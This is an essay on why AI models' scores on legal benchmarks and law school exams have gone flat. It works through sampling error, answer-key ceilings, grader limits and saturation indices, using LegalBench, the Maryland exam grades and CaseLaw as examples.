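# Have AI models stopped improving at legal and professional work? Telling capability plateaus from benchmark saturation and grader limits

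## What a test score measures and why it can stop rising

A benchmark is a set of tasks with an agreed way of grading them. Developers of AI language models publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and outside testers run the same tasks on many models and rank the results. Buyers use the rankings to choose software, and forecasters use the trend from one model to the next to judge how fast AI is improving. In law and some other professions, new models have sometimes scored about the same as the ones before them. The term "flat scores" refers to this pattern, whatever its cause.

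Claude Fable 5.1 is a recent case of a model that improved on other tests but not on LegalBench, a large public collection of legal reasoning questions. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released it on September 1, 2026 as the successor to June's Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In the comparison table in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model scored higher than the old one on every test, including 52.6% against 24.7% on a set of scientific research tasks and 55.8% against 42.0% on a set of coding tasks. On October 13, 2026, the *LegalBench* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a testing company, had Fable 5 in first place with 88.56% and Fable 5.1 in second with 88.51%. On a test of 2,000 questions, that gap of 0.05 points would be one answer.

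Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and its table includes no dedicated law test. Fable 5.1 may therefore have improved at research and code but not at law, or it may have improved at law in ways that LegalBench cannot detect. The two scores are consistent with either explanation. Following a single answer through the scoring process helps show why.

### From one answer to a published score

One LegalBench question reads, "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?" The answer key lists Rule 4, which governs the first notice a defendant gets of a lawsuit. One model that Vals AI tested answered that the requirements are mainly in Rule 5, which governs the serving of later papers, and went through that rule's subsections. Its response was marked "incorrect", although it added at the end that Rule 4 covers the summons and complaint.

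First, the task itself can be flawed. Nothing in the question restricts "notice" to notice of a suit. Vals AI calls the question tricky for that reason, and a lawyer who read the word broadly could defend the answer marked wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, recommends tasks on which two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. The notice question probably doesn't meet that standard. The guide also describes coding tasks that required a script but didn't specify a file path, while the grading code looked for the script at one particular path, so a model could do the work and still fail. Public questions carry a different risk, since a model may have seen them, with their answers, during training. Some test makers therefore keep a held-out set of private tasks so that nobody can train on them.

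A published score reflects both the model and the harness, which is the software around the model during a test, including its tools, instructions, limits and file handling. For a one-line question, the harness is little more than a prompt and some settings, but the settings still matter. Many models let the tester choose how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning generally helps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an intergovernmental group, says in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different hosting companies may also serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one runs a compressed version or accepts shorter documents.

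Each attempt a model makes at a task is a trial, and a second trial may give a different answer. This can happen even when the tester sets temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, because the way a provider batches requests can alter the result. A model may also refuse a task, or a safety filter may intervene. Anthropic counted safety-filter interventions as zeros for Fable 5 on one of the business tests in its comparison table, which makes that older model look weaker at the work than it is. A score can also be too high, as when a model with internet access looks up the benchmark's answers.

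A grader decides whether the output is right. The grader can be a person, a piece of code, or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. Code costs little to run and is consistent, but a program that looks for the exact string "Rule 4" will reject "FRCP 4". This is a false fail, where the grader rejects work that meets the standard. A false pass is the opposite error, where the grader accepts work that doesn't meet the standard. LLM judges handle differences in wording better, but a judge deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is the same kind of system as the one being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check an LLM judge's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample. For long pieces of work, the grader usually has a rubric, which is a checklist of items called criteria.

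A scoring rule turns these verdicts into points, and the choice of rule can change the score a great deal. If a model succeeds on a task 75% of the time, the chance that it succeeds in all of three independent trials is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds in at least one is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A tester could correctly publish 42%, 75% or 98% for the same model on the same task, because each figure measures something different. Testers who grade with rubrics face a similar choice. They can report the criterion pass rate, which is the share of individual criteria that the work meets, or the all-pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. A memo that meets 49 of 50 criteria counts as 98% under the first and zero under the second.

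Last, the tester averages over all the tasks. The average can stay the same while scores on individual tasks change, for example if a gain in reading contracts cancels a loss in recalling rules. The 88.5% is also the accuracy on only a sample of legal questions, so it is an estimate of what most readers want to know, which is how the model would do on questions of this kind in general. Item response theory, a statistical tool for generalizing from such a sample, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on one scale, so that hard and easy questions need not count as the same evidence. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a related family of statistical models to quantify the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

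### Four kinds of legal test

Short questions with an answer key are the oldest and cheapest kind of test. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LEGALBENCH*, assembled 162 tasks from 36 data sources and sorted them by six types of legal reasoning, such as spotting the issue, recalling the rule and applying it to the facts. In one example from the paper, a company called BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The question is where it has its "principal place of business", which helps determine whether a federal court may hear a suit against it. The Supreme Court held in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* that the phrase means the place from which a corporation's senior officers direct it, so the answer is California. The answer key needs only that one word, and a few lines of code can grade the responses.

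Law exam essays call for the reasoning as well as the result. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) draws 2,841 open questions, along with multiple-choice ones, from 340 exams at the University of Zurich. The model typically gets the course name, the exam question and the standard guidance that law students follow, and it writes an essay. Three LLM judges compare the essay with the professor's reference answer and deduct points for faults such as invented statute citations. The lowest of the three scores counts, which limits the effect of a judge that scores its own model family too generously. Professors can also do the grading themselves. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's models their final exams and graded the answers.

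Deliverables are documents that a lawyer would hand to a client or a colleague. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions contract redlines, or marked-up drafts, as one task a benchmark might cover. A tester might ask the model to mark up a draft lease for the tenant. One criterion in the rubric could be that the redline caps rent increases, and another that it strikes the landlord's right to enter without warning. A plain answer key would be useless because there is no single correct redline.

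In multi-step agent tasks, the model also has to find its own material. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one such task, which Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, built around the fictional sale of a software company. The agent gets a short instruction from a partner and access to a data room, the collection of files that a buyer inspects before a deal. The room holds eight important contracts among papers that may be irrelevant. The agent must find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board. An LLM judge can then apply a rubric of 57 pass/fail criteria. The harness matters far more here than for a one-line question, since it determines which files the agent can open and how. Mistakes also carry forward, so an agent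 that overlooks a contract early on will write an incomplete memo.

### Why law is hard to grade

A grader can run a piece of software to see whether it works, but legal work seldom has a comparable test. Guha and colleagues point out in their paper on benchmarking that there is no universally accepted measure of what makes a contract good, or of whether a summary captures the right nuance of a judgment. Simply comparing an answer's text with a reference answer is a poor substitute, since "the clause is enforceable" and "the clause is not enforceable" differ by only one word. Fan and colleagues rejected the standard measures of word overlap because an answer can share most of its words with the reference answer and get the law wrong, or share few of them and get it right.

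Experts also disagree. Careful human grading often takes several trained annotators to settle disputes, which is expensive, and two competent teams may still score the same output differently because they value different things. An answer key hides this disagreement, because whoever wrote it had to pick one side of a debatable point, and a model that takes the other side is marked wrong.

The correct answer to a legal question can depend on place and date. Rules often differ between California and New York, so a question that leaves out the jurisdiction may have two right answers. Rules also change. For forty years, the *Chevron* decision required American courts to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. According to TaxProf Blog, the training data for OpenAI's o3 ended before that ruling, so its knowledge was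 out of date when it took Maryland's administrative law exam, which reflected the change. An outdated answer key is a worse problem for tracking progress, because a model that knows the current law loses points for correct answers.

### Six explanations for flat scores

The most discussed explanation for a flat score is a capability plateau, which means that models have stopped getting better at the work itself. There are five other explanations, and models may still be improving under any of them.

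- Sampling noise. The new model is better, but the test has too few questions or trials to show a difference of that size. Noise can exaggerate a gap as easily as hide one, so it accounts for a single flat pair better than for a long run of them.
- A ceiling in the questions or the key. The ceiling is the highest score that flawless work could get on a given test with a given grader. Wrong or disputable keys push it below 100%, and easy questions bring models up to it quickly.
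- Grader error. If false fails hit both models equally often, both scores drop and some gap usually remains. The gap can vanish when the better model's additional good answers are the ones the grader rejects, for example sound arguments that the professor's model answer lacks.
- The scoring rule. Under all-pass scoring, a model that used to meet 40 of 50 criteria on every task and now meets 48 still scores zero.
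- The harness. A cap on answer length or on the number of files a model may open can bind harder on the stronger model, because it had more to add.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stagnation from saturation. A benchmark is stagnant when its top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated when their scores are also close to the ceiling. Many people use "saturated" more loosely for any test that no longer separates the best models, and some use it for tests on which AI matches humans. Akhtar and colleagues reject matching humans as the criterion, because two models can both outscore people and still differ measurably. Saturation can be good news if the test is valid and the models have mastered the task. Stagnation is harder to interpret, because the models may have hit a limit, or the cause may be noise, an insensitive test or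 a flaw in its construction. Telling stagnation from saturation requires knowing where the ceiling is, and Akhtar and colleagues concede that reliable estimates of it are rare.

How to interpret the Fable scores depends on what flawless work would score. If it would score 90% on LegalBench, two models at 88.5% have almost no room left to improve on the test. If it would score 99%, they are about 10 points below what they could have scored, and their near-tie needs another explanation.

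Several explanations for a flat score can hold at once. Suppose one in ten answers in the key is wrong. Flawless work then scores about 90%, so if the current model scores 88.5%, even a much better one can gain only about 1.5 points, and sampling noise may hide that gain. A new safety filter can also offset a model's improvement by blocking some of its answers. A test can have a bad key or a faulty grader just as easily when models have plateaued as when they have improved, so finding a flaw in the test does not by itself establish progress.

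## Differences too small to measure: the law school exam study

The most direct claim of a capability plateau in law comes from the University of Maryland professors, who have run exam experiments since 2023. In spring 2026, a new model got about the same grades as the previous year's model, and the professors suggested that progress may have leveled off. But each model took only eight exams, so one could be better than the other by more than half a letter grade and the results could still look like a tie.

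### The exams and the grades

Law professors began testing chatbots this way soon after ChatGPT appeared. Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, gave it four exams at the University of Minnesota, with 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essays in total, and graded its answers blind as part of their normal grading. It averaged a C+. The Maryland professors tested GPT-4 the same year. It got a C in constitutional law and in law and economics, a C- in criminal law, a B- in property, and a B in two tax courses, according to the title of their paper as listed in Wagner (2025), *From C Student to Valedictorian*.

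TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* reproduces the abstract and conclusion of the 2025 paper. GPT-4-turbo, which the professors had tested three semesters earlier, would have received grades between B+ and D. In spring 2025 they tested o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. They set its reasoning effort to "high" and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. It got three A+s, one A, one A-, two B+s and a B. *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* (Brown, 2025) reports that the A+s were in constitutional law, property and legal profession.

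The professors had explanations for two of the low grades. The B was in administrative law, where o3's training data predated the end of *Chevron* deference. One of the B+s was in secured transactions, the law of loans backed by collateral, where the professors had failed to give o3 a key part of the exam instructions.

In spring 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, using a new "xhigh" setting for reasoning effort. TaxProf Blog lists its grades as "two A+s, three As, two As" and a B+. Since As are listed twice, the second pair were almost certainly A-s whose minus signs were lost in publication. The table counts them as A-s and converts grades to points on a common American scale.

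| Grade | Points | o3, spring 2025 | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 4.33 | 3 | 2 |
| A | 4.00 | 1 | 3 |
| A- | 3.67 | 1 | 2 |
| B+ | 3.33 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 3.79 | 3.92 |

The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3, and arguably did worse when you account for o3's two explained grades. They thought the apparent plateau might reflect trends on other legal benchmarks, and that it made theoretical sense. They also wrote that it might be noise in a small sample, and that new technology might raise grades again. They plan to continue the experiment in future semesters.

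Later accounts of the study left out some of that caution. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* answered "Maybe not" and quoted the sentence about an apparent plateau, but omitted the next sentence, about noise. Sag, in *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, an open letter to fellow law professors at Emory University, wrote without qualification that performance "had plateaued at A-range".

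A year earlier, commentators had been enthusiastic about AI's progress. Above the Law's *An AI Program May Soon Be The One With The Best Grades* (2025) raised the question of what another four months of progress would bring. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *ChatGPT Gets an A+*, one host suggested that o3 had almost reached artificial general intelligence, at least on law exams.

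People read even more into a side experiment from 2025. The professors gave o3 the torts exam a second time, along with 70,000 words of class notes, and it did slightly worse. The professors called this a single data point. The podcast hosts compared it to over-studying for the bar exam, and Wagner, who runs a contract software company, took it as validation of the company's product design. Two answers to the same exam can differ by chance, so this result is very weak evidence that long prompts hurt performance, although they may well do so.

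### Up or down?

On the plain averages, GPT-5.5 did better than o3 by 0.13 points, which is less than half the distance between an A- and an A. Other ways of counting give other answers. Three of o3's grades were A+s against two for GPT-5.5, so o3 wins on top marks. GPT-5.5 wins on grades of A- or better, by seven to five. (If the blog's version is right after all and the doubtful pair were As, GPT-5.5 averages 4.00 and its lead grows to 0.21.)

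Without the two grades that the professors explained away, o3 averages 4.00 on the other six, 0.08 above GPT-5.5. Whether GPT-5.5 scores higher or lower than o3 therefore depends on whether those two grades count.

Leaving out secured transactions is defensible, since the missing instructions were the professors' mistake. Leaving out administrative law is more debatable. A model that doesn't know about a landmark ruling is worse at administrative law, even if the only reason is that its training data ended before the ruling.

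The bigger problem is that the correction drops grades only for o3. Removing a model's worst results will nearly always raise its average, even when there are good reasons to remove them, and there may also be a good reason to discount GPT-5.5's B+. It would be fairer to drop the same two courses for both models. If the same eight courses were used in both years, GPT-5.5's average on the remaining six could be anywhere from 3.78 to 4.06, depending on which grades it got in the two dropped courses. That range includes o3's 4.00.

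### How much eight exams can show

A model's average on eight exams depends partly on which eight it took. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, which is roughly how far an average would typically land from its long-run value if someone kept repeating the test with new questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the method for AI tests, which starts by treating the questions as a random draw from a huge pool of possible questions.

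To get the standard error, take the standard deviation of the grades, which measures how spread out they are, and divide it by the square root of the number of exams. For o3 the standard deviation is 0.53, so the standard error is 0.53/√8, or about 0.19. For GPT-5.5 it is 0.34/√8, or about 0.12. The standard error of the difference between two separate averages combines them:

√(0.19² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.22

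Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error. The gap between o3 and GPT-5.5 is 0.13, or a bit over half a standard error.

Even that calculation makes the data look more precise than they are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the standard formulas, which assume that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, are unreliable below a few hundred data points, and here each model has only eight. A cruder check avoids the bell curve by splitting the sixteen grades into two groups of eight in every possible way and counting how often the groups are at least as far apart as o3 and GPT-5.5 were. Measured in grade steps, this happens in about 71% of the splits, so a gap of this size is what one would expect if the choice of model made no difference to the grade.

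That doesn't establish that the models are equally good. With a correction for the small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.36 to +0.61 points, so GPT-5.5 could be a full grade step worse than o3 or nearly two steps better. To show that two models perform the same, researchers have to decide beforehand what size of difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind, called equivalence bounds. If the bound for law exams were one grade step, the Maryland interval would extend past it in both directions.

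GPT-5.5 would have needed about six A+s and two As to score significantly higher than o3 on a standard t-test. Five A+s and three As would have missed the usual threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one grade step, the professors would need roughly 30 exams per model. For a true difference of 0.13, they would need about 200, more than most law schools give in a semester.

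Small samples can show large changes, though. GPT-4's six grades from 2023 average about 2.4, which is more than four standard errors below o3's 3.79, even if the courses weren't all the same. So the experiment detected the improvement between 2023 and 2025. Grades had been rising by about 0.7 points a year, and another year at that rate would have taken GPT-5.5 to A+ in everything, but it got two A+s out of eight. That is some evidence that the rise in grades slowed, which is a much weaker claim than saying they plateaued.

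It would also have had to slow down, because o3's average was only 0.54 points below the top of the scale.

### What else changed between the two springs

A+ is the highest grade a professor can give, so the three A+s among o3's eight grades could not be improved on. The professors describe GPT-5.5's results as "far short of superhuman", which is fair for a B+. But an answer much better than any student has ever written would get the same A+ as one that barely beat the class. Moving up a grade is also probably hardest near the top, since an A+ on a curve requires doing better than nearly everyone else.

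The curve also makes grades hard to compare across years, because a curved grade ranks an exam against that year's students. If the spring 2026 classes wrote better exams than the 2025 classes, perhaps because more students studied with AI, GPT-5.5 needed a better answer than o3 did to earn the same grade. The exams were different too, and one year's set may have been harder for a language model.

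Grading conditions may also have changed. At the end of the 2025 paper, the professors proposed a stricter design for the next round. The model would get the syllabus or a list of cases, any new cases it needed and the full exam instructions. It would also make occasional deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes, as a hurried student would, and the registrar would paste its answers into the normal exam software so that the professors could grade them truly blind. Any of these changes that the professors adopted in 2026 would have made that round less comparable with the one before. Better instructions could raise grades, while deliberate mistakes and blind grading could lower them.

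The wording of the prompt also affects exam results. Wagner reports that in one of the earlier experiments, asking GPT-4 to spell out its reasoning in detail raised its performance on an income tax exam by nearly 50%. Sag points out that the published law exam results all come from very simple prompts, and that a determined student with the course materials could get much better results from the same model. The Maryland grades are therefore best read as showing how each model performs with a simple prompt.

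Professors graded these exams, so an LLM judge can't have hidden an improvement, as it might on other benchmarks. But each exam had a single grader, and another professor might have chosen a different grade. Eric Posner, a law professor quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, thinks every exam probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades". One step on the grading scale is worth a third of a point, so raising two of a model's eight grades by one step each would raise its average by 0.08, which is most of the gap between o3 and GPT-5.5.

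The professors could remove several of these problems by giving o3 and GPT-5.5 the same exams in the same semester and having one grader mark both models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The curve, the students and the difficulty of the questions would then be the same for both models.

### Sampling error on bigger tests

Most legal benchmarks have far more than eight items, and the arithmetic is kinder to them. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

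√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 84% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for a score of 88.5% on 2,000 legal questions. The difference between two models with legal scores near that level has a standard error of about 1 point. So when two models nearly tie, as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 do on LegalBench, the true difference could still be about 2 points in either direction.

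The formula for a difference assumes that the two models took separate tests. When they answer the same questions, comparing them question by question works better. Suppose an older model gets 850 of 1,000 questions right and a newer one gets 875. Treated as two separate scores, the 2.5-point gap is 1.6 standard errors, too little to be sure of. But suppose both models got the same 803 questions right and the same 78 wrong. Those 881 questions don't help separate the models. On the other 119, the newer model was right 72 times and the older one 47. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would be unusual. The 2.5-point gap is now 2.3 standard errors, which most researchers would accept as a real difference.

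Pairing works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. It reduces the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, since it takes no extra questions, and recommends that developers publish paired differences along with their scores. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Wang (2025) found that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. Pairing requires question-level results for both models, so a leaderboard that lists only totals isn't enough.

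Running each question several times also helps, up to a point. A score depends partly on luck, both in which questions are chosen and in which answer the model gives on each run. Repeated runs average out only the second kind. Miller works through a case where question difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model always misses to ones it always gets right. In that case, two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it in half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For Maryland, ten o3 essays per exam would have made each grade more reliable, but would have given the professors a lot of extra marking and left the number of exams at eight.

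Repeated runs matter because a model's score can vary a lot from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce this noise, because it changes the model's behavior and can make scores more variable from question to question.

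The number of questions can also overstate how much evidence a benchmark provides. Benchmarks often ask several questions about the same document, and a model that misreads a contract may get them all wrong. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large, so DROP was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,918 blinded comparisons by 16 law professors. That is far more than in Maryland's study, but the comparisons cover only 40 questions, so they amount to much less than 2,918 independent pieces of evidence.

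Testers can work out in advance how many questions they need. The chance that a test will detect a true difference of a given size is its statistical power, and 80% is a common target. For two models scoring near 85% on separate sets of questions, the number of questions per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / d²

where d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. With d at 3 percentage points, n is about 2,200. Because d is squared, small differences get expensive quickly. A 5-point gap takes about 800 questions, and a 1-point gap takes about 20,000. Pairing would halve these figures if the correlation between the two models' scores were 0.5, as in the example with 119 split answers.

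Real tests may need more questions than that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical AI testing setups are 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is double the reported one, the tester needs four times as many questions.

So a benchmark with 2,000 questions can easily miss an improvement of 1 or 2 points from one model to the next, but it is much less likely to miss several in a row. Gains of 2 points in each of five releases would add up to 10 points, about ten times the standard error of the difference between the first and last scores. If scores stay flat over that many releases, sampling error alone can't explain it.

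## Ceilings set by the questions and the answer key

A test with thousands of questions has little sampling error, but its scores can still reach a ceiling and go flat. One reason is that few questions still separate strong models. Suppose that on a 2,000-question test, the best models all answer the same 1,700 questions correctly and all miss the same 160. Only the other 140 separate them. If an older model gets half of those right and a newer one gets 60%, their scores differ by 14 questions, or 0.7 percentage points. Adding harder questions would fix this.

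Another reason is a bad answer key, which limits what even flawless work can score. Wrong answers in the key also shrink the gaps between models below the ceiling, because a model sometimes earns a point by making the same mistake as the key. On a yes/no test, a model with true accuracy a, graded against a key with error rate e, scores on average

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

as long as the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. With e at 8%, a model that improves from 90% to 95% goes from 83.6% to 87.8%, so 5 points of real improvement add only 4.2 points to the score.

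Ambiguous and outdated answers lower the ceiling too. The ceiling drops further each time a change in the law makes more answers outdated, so a model with current knowledge could lose points from one year to the next on an unchanged test.

The 160 questions that every model missed could be very difficult, or the answer key could be wrong about them, and it is hard to tell which from a leaderboard alone.

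### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text-based benchmarks, including LegalBench. AI developers regularly report results on most of these benchmarks when they release a model. The researchers scored each benchmark from 0 to 1 on a saturation index, which is higher when the top models' scores are closer together. Saturation was high or very high (0.7 or above) on 29 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high (0.9 or above).

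Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% for benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% for those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects in an analysis of all the properties together. Developers may be tuning their models to the same tests year after year, though a study of this kind can't establish the cause.

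Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is defined. It compares the gap between models with the standard error, which is smaller on a larger test.

Keeping the questions private didn't seem to help, since private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues advise test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. In any case, secrecy can stop models from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't make easy questions harder or correct a wrong key.

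Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either, but benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, and these were more saturated than the rest. They were also older, averaging 51 months against 31, so it is unclear whether the quality problems contributed to the saturation.

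### What the saturation index measures

The index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first-placed and fifth-placed models, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the five models are tied, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls toward 0.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error with the usual formula for a difference between two scores, but they replace the number of questions, n, with an effective sample size equal to the square root of n. A test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. They did this because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the real n, the largest ones would look unsaturated even if their top models had very close scores.

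On Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard of October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56% and Gemini 3.7 Flash was fifth with 87.26%, a gap of 1.30 points. If the test had 10,000 questions, using the effective sample size would give a standard error of 4.6 points, an R of 0.28 and an S of 0.92, which is very high saturation. Using all 10,000 would give a standard error of 0.46 points, an R of 2.8 and an S of 0.0004, so the same five scores would put LegalBench in the lowest of the study's five saturation categories.

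The full LegalBench dataset is larger than that. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues report that its 162 tasks average 500 to 600 samples each, or roughly 81,000 to 97,000 in total. The table also includes a smaller number because testers sometimes run only part of a dataset this large. The last row is for Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a leaderboard based on Harvey's private set of 120 long legal assignments. On November 19, 2026, its top model completed 27.08% of the tasks and its fifth-placed model 23.33%.

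| Test | Number of questions or tasks | S with n^0.5 | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, if a tester ran a small part | 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| LegalBench, illustrative size | 10,000 | 0.92 | below 0.01 |
| LegalBench, approximate full dataset | 90,000 | 0.79 | below 0.01 |
| HLAB-Vals-1.1 | 120 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

The label a benchmark gets depends heavily on the choice of sample size. When Akhtar and colleagues reran their analysis with the full sample size, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. So the index is more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

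The cut-offs between categories are also conventions. Akhtar and colleagues describe Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test with an index of 0.22, as still separating the top models well. But its R is 1.23, below the 1.96 they require before treating two models as statistically different.

The Harvey result shows a more basic limitation of the index. Its index of 0.96 is higher than LegalBench's 0.92, although the best model on the Harvey test fails almost three-quarters of the tasks. The index reflects only that the top five models score close together relative to the noise on a 120-task test, so it doesn't show that models have nearly mastered the work.

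The index can't show where the ceiling is, because it includes no independent estimate of what flawless work would score. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they use the highest observed score as a stand-in, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. In their data, Math-500, a set of math problems on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, has an index of 0.92. LiveBench, a regularly updated general test on which the top models score only about 79%, has a higher index of 0.99. The top models are near the maximum score on Math-500, but they may still have about 20 points to gain on LiveBench.

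### Counting LegalBench errors

Vals AI describes LegalBench as "largely saturated" because the top models are bunched near 88%. The scores look less flat if you count errors instead of correct answers. An early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scored 84.32%, and Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88.56%. Accuracy rose 4.24 points in about 15 months, while the error rate fell from 15.68% to 11.44%, a 27% reduction.

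The percentage reduction is larger if some of the errors come from the test. If 8 points of error are unfixable because the answer key is wrong or the question has no single right answer, the errors a better model could avoid fell from 7.68 points to 3.44, or by 55%. The 8-point figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed unfixable errors (points) | Ceiling | Fixable errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixable errors, Claude Fable 5 | Reduction |
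|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15.68 | 11.44 | 27% |
| 4 | 96% | 11.68 | 7.44 | 36% |
| 8 | 92% | 7.68 | 3.44 | 55% |
| 11 | 89% | 4.68 | 0.44 | 91% |

The same two scores could therefore reflect either a modest improvement or the near-elimination of fixable errors. Unless Fable 5 gained many points by matching wrong answers in the key, the unfixable share can't be much more than 11 points, since the model got everything else right. The choice of ceiling also strongly affects any growth curve fitted to LegalBench scores.

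A ceiling can't fully explain the LegalBench scores, however. OpenAI's models gained less than a point over several releases, from 86.02% for GPT 5 (August 2025) to 86.97% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They still had some room to improve, since Fable 5 scored about 1.6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. Even if 8 points of error are unfixable, GPT-5.6 Sol made only 16% fewer fixable errors than GPT 5.

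There is some reason to think the ceiling is high. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues limited LegalBench to questions with unambiguous answers, and their paper treats every task as having an objectively correct one. At release, they knew of no errors in the data except stray and missing characters from scanning legal documents. But that doesn't mean they searched for errors, and the question about notice in the Federal Rules shows that the benchmark contains at least one ambiguous item.

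Scores also vary by type of reasoning. According to Vals AI, the best models score about 92% on spotting issues and drawing conclusions, but the top score is 84% on rhetorical understanding, which includes tasks such as identifying what function a passage serves in a court's decision. Models may be worse at this. I would also expect lawyers to disagree more often on these questions, since a passage can serve two functions at once, and that disagreement would lower the ceiling for this category.

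### CaseLaw: a harder test, then another apparent ceiling

LegalBench is public and hasn't changed since 2023. Vals AI keeps the questions in its *CaseLaw* benchmark private and has already replaced them once. It built the benchmark with the legal technology company Jurisage. Models answer questions about Canadian court decisions that they are given, for example by picking the most relevant precedent for a situation or quoting the passage that defines a term.

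Models were scoring almost 90% on the first version. Vals AI then wrote a second version with harder questions about more recent cases, and every model scored below 80%. As of May 4, 2026, Grok 4.3 was first with 79.31%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 73.42%. Vals AI has since archived the second version too, saying that performance "has saturated".

The first version fits the pattern of a test with too few hard questions, because scores fell again on harder ones. Whether the second version was saturated is more doubtful. Vals AI itself wrote that there was "still significant room for improvement". The top models weren't especially close together either, with 11 points between first and fifth place, or about three standard errors on a test of 300 questions. The saturation index would be about 0.58, in the middle category.

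The order of the models is odder than the top score, because OpenAI's newer models mostly did worse on this test than an older one. GPT 4.1, from early 2025, got 69.88%, while its successors GPT 5, GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.5 all got about 66%.

A bad answer key can't fully explain that. Grok 4.3 scored 79% against the same key, 13 points higher than GPT 5.5, so the ceiling is at least 79%, setting aside any points Grok 4.3 got by luck or grader error. On any leaderboard, the best score so far is a rough lower limit on the ceiling, and a flat series of models well below it needs another explanation.

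Vals AI's comments suggest one possible cause. Models often found only part of the relevant passage, and they relied on general knowledge when instructed to use the documents. Some questions also ask for only an excerpt, so a model that adds a helpful explanation may lose points. The grader is another possible cause, since Vals AI switched it from GPT 4 Turbo to GPT 5.1 in November 2025, and GPT 5.1 is also the model in second place.

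Grok 4.3's score of 79% could still be close to the ceiling. Vals AI could check by having lawyers review the roughly 62 of 300 questions that the model missed. The lawyers would see the model's answer and the key's answer without knowing which was which. If they preferred the model's answer on 50 of the 62, flawless work would score only about 83%, and Grok 4.3 would be close to that limit. If they preferred it on 5, flawless work would score about 98%, and most of the errors would be the model's own.

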